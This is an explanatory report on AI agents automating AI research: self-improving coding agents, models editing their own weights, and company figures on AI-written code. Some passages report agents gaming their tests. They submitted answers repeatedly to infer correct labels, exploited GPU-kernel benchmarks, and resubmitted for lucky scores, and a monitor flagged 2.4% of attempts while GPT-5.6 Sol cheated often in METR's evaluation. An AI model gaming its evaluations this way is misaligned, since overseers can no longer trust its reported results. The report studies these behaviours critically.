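PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% right if it learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4% right.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

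This comparison favours the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that test, including lucky random starting values. Some found ways to cheat, such as changing one answer and working out the correct label from whether the score rose.

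The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of goals. The study covers ten faults in language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). It is not an independent confirmation, because two of the three researchers had also worked on the weak-to-strong project and Anthropic employs or funds part of the team.

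For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method needed to make progress on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

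The agents reduced all ten faults. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the gains did not carry over, so using several different benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison,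 and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help in the later study either. In the earlier weak-to-strong project, assigning each agent a different broad direction had helped considerably, because otherwise they all drifted towards the same few methods. The literature survey may have made this guidance less useful in the later study, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

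The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This resembles the step in the research loop where one model helps train a more capable one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

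A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

### Why a measurable goal changed the outcome

The agents that failed the shadow evaluations and the ones that reduced all ten faults both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models cannot explain the different results. Much of the difference probably comes from the score that the second group could use. After each short training run, those agents knew whether their method had improved on the best one so far. An agent that received another "reject" had no comparable way to tell which change would bring its paper closer to acceptance.

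People had also made the hardest decisions in advance: what to measure, which data made a fair test, and how good a result had to be. The agents in the shadow evaluations made these kinds of decisions badly.

The standards differed too. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. The score does not measure originality, whereas a conference reviewer might object that these methods have little of it. The agent software and experiment length also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

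Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing good tests. For some questions, nobody may know how to design one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-check questions could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. It is also unknown how much of AI research people can turn into scored tasks. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the open-ended skills they tested may not be necessary for faster AI progress.

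### What agents can do at each step

The ratings below are a judgement based on these few studies, most of which used models from before September 2026.

| Research step | How well agents do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier work | Reliably | Graders praised the literature reviews, though the final papers cited far fewer sources than the originals (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Proposing first ideas | With help | Larger models proposed about three worthwhile experiments in five, but judged their own proposals less well (*rTaste*) |
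| Writing code and running experiments | Reliably | Agents completed the engineering on both questions (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Improving a method against a score | Reliably, once people have built the test | Agents reduced all ten faults (Chen and colleagues) |
| Making a method work at production scale | With help, on little evidence | One transferred method gave no clear gain (Wen and colleagues) |
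| Designing a convincing experiment | Poorly | Agents relied on artificial data and hand-picked traits (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Checking results | With help | Running code exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed in the text (Times Higher Education) |
| Changing direction after criticism | Poorly | Agents added caveats instead of starting over (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Managing time and money | Poorly | Two agents left most of their model budget unspent, and another ran out early (Kirgis and colleagues) |
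| Contributing something new | Poorly | 20% of agent papers did so, against 89% of human papers (Times Higher Education) |

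## Agents that rewrite their own code and speed up AI training

AI agents do best when people give them a score to improve, and that score can be the agent's own performance. An agent consists partly of ordinary code, so a language model that writes code can edit the program it runs in. It can also edit the program that trains the next model. Most experiments of both kinds use the same loop:

1. Copy the current version of the program.
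2. Have a language model propose a change and write it into the copy.
3. Run the copy on a set of test tasks and score it.
4. Keep the copy if it scores better than the current version, and otherwise discard it.
5. Start again from the version that won.

The loop can change the agent's software, the training code that turns data into a model, or the weights of the model itself. The agent's software is the easiest to change, because a new version can be tested as soon as it is written. Better training code produces the same model with less computing power, or a better model with the same amount.

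### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether each change was an improvement. Several of these researchers had also worked on The AI Scientist.

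The experiment started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent agent, which read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent first tried ten tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more, and the top performers tried another 140.

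Unlike the basic loop, this system keeps every working version in an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance. Keeping the weaker versions turned out to be useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that the basic loop would have thrown away for scoring below their parents.

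After about two weeks, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. The best agent could view and replace single lines instead of whole files, made several attempts at each task, and had a model choose among the results. The changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

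To test whether it mattered that the agents edited themselves, the researchers also did a control run in which the original agent made all the changes. Progress soon levelled off. This suggests that better coding agents also made better changes to their own code, which is necessary for a feedback loop. This effect may be easier to get with coding agents than elsewhere, since improving a coding agent is itself a coding task.

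### AIDE², a research agent that improved over eight days

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. They work at Weco AI, whose engineers developed the company's own research agent over two years.

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program for a task until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and grades the new version by how well it does in the inner loop. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the software of other agents. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner ones on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because testing a version cost far more than proposing it.

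The research agent sees its score on public data while it works, but its grade is the average score of its final solutions on private data, so it can't optimise the grade directly. Because all versions have the same budget, a better grade has to come from a better method.

The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 versions, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites each beat the best version before them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent scored 0.749. The starting agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco agent, so more than half of the rise only matched work people had already done. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

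The original agent always built on its best solution so far, which can lead to a dead end. The final version switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also uses short summaries instead of putting its full history into every prompt, as the original did. This made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the agent can run more steps for the same money.

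Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one did. Some additions are probably useless. For example, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent chose in the later tests. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts produce the gains.

To rule out overfitting to the selection tasks, the agents were tested on four benchmarks not used in the run: programming contests, Kaggle contests, research code for machine learning, and a physics-based weather model. The final version matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four. A version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on the Kaggle contests and the weather model, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. The weather result is the best evidence of a general improvement because the selection tasks included nothing like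 it, but it comes from a single task with three repetitions.

Reward hacking also became less common. The researchers had the agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a graphics processor. They then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the original agent exploited the test in 55% of 38 cases, the version from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final version in 32%. Weco's own agent did so in 39%.

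The final version leads Weco's agent by only about three cases, but the drop from 55% is harder to attribute to chance. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop never selected for less reward hacking. But it did select for results on private data, which works against solutions that only do well on public data, and one rewrite added a reminder of this to the agent's prompts.

### The cost of testing and the problem of overfitting

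Testing M versions on N tasks takes M × N runs, so a wider search needs many more runs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system designed to avoid these tests. ELITE proposes seven changes at a time and writes each into a separate copy of the same agent. A language model reads the resulting programs, identifies which changes complement or conflict with each other, and writes a compatible set into one new version. Automatic checks confirm that this version runs and can use its tools. Benchmark testing begins only after the whole process is over.

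The table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
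| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two older methods used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks for practice and final scoring, and they barely improved on the other two benchmarks. ELITE almost matched their SWE-bench Pro scores without that practice and improved on all three benchmarks.

The small differences between the three methods on SWE-bench Pro mean little. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. A typical sample of 60 tasks would therefore include about 18 broken ones, while the three methods' scores differ by fewer than two tasks.

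Without tests, however, ELITE can't detect when a new version is worse. In one run of ten rounds, it accepted five new versions, and the score dropped twice. The first accepted version raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the other four together added only 5 points. When the researchers instead tested all seven copies in each round and kept the best, the SWE-bench Pro score reached 91.7%, but the scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than ELITE's. This comparison rests on a single run.

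High scores on the practice tasks with little benefit elsewhere are a sign of overfitting. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, identify three causes: changes that encode details of the practice tasks, lucky scores that the loop mistakes for progress, and extra complexity that nobody removes. Their method keeps the tests but restricts what the loop may propose and accept:

- Each proposal may contain only a few changes, and fewer as the run goes on, which makes it easier to see what helped.
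- Before any test, a language model rejects changes that contain names, values or answers from the practice tasks.
- A new version may not score below the best result so far by more than the usual random variation.
- If the score rises by more than that variation, the cost still has to satisfy ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS. Here ΔC is the relative increase in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are fixed in advance. A larger gain may therefore cost more.
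- The loop marks parts that have brought no recent gain for deletion.

In one experiment, the agent practised on 120 legal tasks, and the researchers then tried it on three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Version | Score on practice tasks | Average on the three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Loop without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
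| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted loop gained the most on the practice tasks and almost nothing elsewhere, while its token use more than doubled. RRSI gained less on the practice tasks but more on new ones. The transfer was smaller in coding, where an agent that improved by 6.0 points on its practice benchmark gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Faster code for training models

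AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve algorithms, including some for chip design. A person supplies a program and a way to score it, Gemini models propose changes, and the system builds on the programs that score well. The programs it improved include a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini.

The kernel became 23% faster, but Gemini's total training time fell by only about 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that. Still, a Gemini model made the training of Gemini models slightly faster, which is a working example of the half of the software loop for which The AI Scientist provides no evidence.

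Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, takes the simplest approach. An agent repeatedly edits the same piece of training code and keeps each edit that improves the trained model's score on validation data, which the model does not learn from.

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up, as much as possible, a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Jack Clark lists the results in *Automating AI Research*. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast on average. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, Opus 4.6 reached 30 times the following February, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which ran the tests itself.

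These results show that newer models are much better at optimising code, but not that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. The starting program evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have spent years optimising the code that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to what such a loop has achieved on that code. The four figures cannot be multiplied together, because each is measured against the same unmodified program.

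### Changing the weights

PostTrainBench tests whether agents can further train small models to score higher on benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine. Clark reports that the models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions trained by AI companies' own researchers.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a programming environment that blocked all training. The model could write code to overwrite its weights and could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited version with the original. The researchers call this self-rewriting.

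They used four sizes of the same model, Qwen3.5. The largest has 27 billion parameters, or weights. In one session, it learned that about 80% of its answers had run out of space, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity for the two kinds of answers and found a direction, u, along which they differed. It then slightly weakened this direction in two matrices of an early layer:

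W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session, the model raised one setting in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. More of its answers finished within the length limit, so the gain may have little to do with better mathematical reasoning.

The smaller models failed. Most of the 2-billion-parameter model's code did not run, and it never made an edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, solved no problems in its own tests and then withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-parameter model also added noise but submitted the result, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That may be true, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and all four models come from one family.

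The researchers also damaged a copy of each model by overwriting part of one matrix with noise. Only the largest model could repair its copy. It identified the faulty matrix and limited the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. It also altered 19 healthy matrices unnecessarily. Changing only the faulty matrix would have raised accuracy to 55%.

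Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight consecutive sessions, but the gains did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each of the three edits the model submitted replaced the previous one. The model withdrew its edit in the other five sessions. If the sessions were independent, three edits would come out in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance.

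### Why most of these gains do not compound

For gains to compound, an improved system has to be better at finding the next improvement. The eight-day run of AIDE² did not test this, because Weco's own agent wrote all the rewrites. In a separate comparison, which they call the ignition test, the researchers let the version from the middle of the run do the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved version and 0.782 for Weco's agent. The improved version got close to its final level in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much and more runs would have been too expensive.

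Another obstacle is that the underlying model stays the same. Better agent software makes better use of a model's abilities, but eventually there is little left to gain. ELITE's progress after its first accepted version fits this pattern. New models have made a bigger difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50% on SWE-bench with a model from 2024, while Clark gives a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agent software and the sample of tasks also differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

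In all these systems, people also choose the tasks and decide what counts as better. Once an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the loop can't select for further improvement until somebody builds a harder test, and agents have so far been poor at designing convincing experiments.

Finally, checking whether a change works can cost more than the change is worth. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this with agents that worked through a series of coding and computer tasks and could improve their software or notes along the way. They count the total cost in tokens:

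total tokens = tokens for the tasks + tokens for self-improvement

They call the second part the RSI tax. For the three most elaborate methods, including RRSI, it was larger than the cost of the tasks themselves in all four combinations of two models and two sets of tasks. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tax. In one combination, the EvoSkill method used 497 million tokens to retest old versions of its skills and 182 million on the tasks. Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' tax went on versions or skills that the agent never used afterwards.

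The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the model looked at its recent failures and revised a short note to itself, without any testing. The simple method matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that never changed, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points while using 3.6% more tokens. But some of the differences are tiny, and in one setting it beat the best of the three by only one task out of 89.

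The test also put the elaborate methods at a disadvantage, because the agents kept what they had learned for only 15 tasks in one benchmark and 89 in the other. EvoSkill and RRSI were designed for an agent that practises first and then works on other tasks. Over thousands of tasks, the resources spent at the start would matter much less. That helps a company that improves an agent once and then uses it widely, but it helps less in a loop that keeps producing new versions, because each version needs testing again.

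## How much of AI companies' development work AI now does

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published figures on how much of their own development work AI does. The companies count different things, including lines of code, completed tasks and the hours that agents run, and nearly all the data is self-reported. But unlike the experiments with self-editing agents, these figures describe real work at companies that build the most advanced models.

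### The share of code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic calculates the percentage by dividing the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all the lines merged into production. The figure is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and because the total includes files that ordinary programs, rather than people, generate. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

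Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%. The two companies may count differently, so the figures don't show that Google is slightly behind. Both also write a lot of code for ordinary products, so neither percentage is specific to AI research.

A count of lines also doesn't measure how much a person contributed to them. If an engineer describes a function in detail, rejects two attempts and corrects the third, the lines can still count as Claude's.

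The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Much of Claude's code also seems to have added to what people would have written anyway, rather than replacing it. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, though Claude's share was probably higher.

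Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have someone spend four years on this, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

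Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% as long as before. That makes it about 1.6 times as fast. In general, Amdahl's law gives the gain when AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In this formula, the gain depends on how much of the project was coding and how much faster the coding became, not on the share of code that AI wrote.

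The other work can also grow. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is much more code to check. If review took 10% of the original time in the example and then doubled, the project would take 74% of its original time, and the gain would fall from about 1.6 to 1.35.

Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed code change before it can be merged. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all of them agree.

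### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic also has an index for research and development as a whole. By this index, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it did most of that work under human supervision. The August figure is the 26% in AISI's letter to the prime minister.

Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, which can review far more records than people could, but one Claude model may miss mistakes that another Claude model makes. The index can also exaggerate a change because it depends on a threshold. If Claude went from doing slightly less than half of many tasks to slightly more than half, the share of work it leads would jump even though the work had hardly changed. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for these effects to explain fully.

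Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds. A Claude model reads the record of a session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

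Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to research, which is a different task from finding the cause of a crash. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

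These percentages are high partly because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The results show improvement between models, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A model with a 64% chance of improving on a bad decision may also make a good one worse, so it would need to distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

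### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a human-directed system that can complete clearly specified research work, including work that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

The success figures that OpenAI emphasises are for shorter tasks. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but providing that direction still takes a researcher's time.

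OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures the amount of work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's hours count the same whether its experiment is useless or produces a breakthrough.

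Agents also appear to do work that people used to do for each other. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. The number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

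In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed at tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ widely by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they can overlap.

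| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

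AI companies report that AI writes most of their code, yet agents do badly at some kinds of programming. Both can be true because the two measures treat human help differently. If a researcher has to correct an agent three times, the task does not count as an unaided success, but the company can still merge thousands of lines that the agent wrote.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will give them more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same, but they may also come to trust the agents with harder tasks, which lowers it. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. If many of the omitted tasks were failures, the published success rates were too high.

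OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas for its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the main ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

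### The "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules that link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. One of the capabilities it tracks is AI self-improvement. The version of the framework from April 2025 has two thresholds for it:

- **High:** the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
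- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. The evidence for this would be either an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A model can therefore reach High while people still direct all the research, whereas Critical is close to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

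None of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold, according to OpenAI's report on their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach it. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not reach the threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests:

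- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause of the failure.
- **KernelGen 1P:** it writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that has to run faster than a reference version and produce the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** it trains an existing model further to improve it at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
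- **MLE-Bench Revised:** it trains a model on data from a competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

OpenAI treats the first two as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary one. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump but notes that scores fell in some places. He thinks the tests are incomplete but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Astra was only slightly ahead of Sol.

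Each of the five tests sets a problem with a correct answer or a score, and agents do best on problems of this kind. None of the tests requires a model to choose a research question or recognise that a whole approach has failed. These omissions matter less for the High threshold, which describes an engineering assistant, than they would for Critical.

More direct evidence comes from a small survey of OpenAI's researchers. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, which is very close to the comparison in the definition of High. But the researchers were comparing a model they use every day with an arrangement they had to imagine, and their preference does not show how much faster they work.

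METR, an outside evaluator, tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and concluded that it was below the Critical level and did not make fully automated AI research possible, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

### What researchers believe they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It suspects many respondents did not think carefully about possible biases, and cites METR's research on how developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

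In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how useful agents are now. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because the Anthropic poll relies on the same kind of judgement. An agent can make work feel faster by removing the effort of typing, even if the person then spends as much time waiting, reading and correcting.

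In METR's next trial, which used newer tools, developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial may have underestimated the gain.

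OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team willing to give up 40% of its people to keep its agents would believe that the agents multiply its output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. By the same reasoning, the answer for computing power implies a multiplier of about 1.4.

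These gains are much smaller than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's poll. The models, companies and questions were different, and output is not really proportional to headcount. People may also be more careful when they have to name a price, even a hypothetical one. At the very least, the comparison suggests that a survey's result depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### What better measurements would need

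To calculate how much AI speeds up research, a company needs to know how researchers spend their time and how much time AI saves on each part of the work. The worked example had only two parts, coding and everything else. With a full list of tasks, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ s₁ + w₂ ÷ s₂ + … + wₙ ÷ sₙ)

Each w is the share of time a task took before AI, and each s is how many times faster the task has become. If AI makes a task slower, for example by creating more code to review, that task's s is below 1.

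In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a list of the tasks involved in developing advanced AI. The list has more than 60 tasks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. They fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. If companies all used this list to report how much of their work AI does, their figures would be easier to compare, and readers could see whether AI does half the work in every phase or nearly all the work in one.

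OpenAI has already used the list to sort the tokens its coding agents process. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Tokens are a poor measure of importance, though. An agent may need millions of tokens to repair a program but only one sentence to suggest abandoning a project, so a small share of tokens does not prove that agents have little influence on planning.

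*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital such as computing power instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. Time records are harder to misread than counts of code. If AI has taken over debugging, researchers should spend fewer hours on it, and the records would also show whether those hours had moved to code review.

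Time records still don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. To measure that, a company would have to assign tasks at random to be done with or without AI, as METR did. This has become harder, since researchers who would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents are unlikely to accept months of work without them. A company could instead withhold only the newest model on randomly chosen tasks and give researchers the previous one. The trial would measure how much each new model adds, which matters most for a feedback loop.

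Any measure that counts successful tasks also needs a definition of success. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

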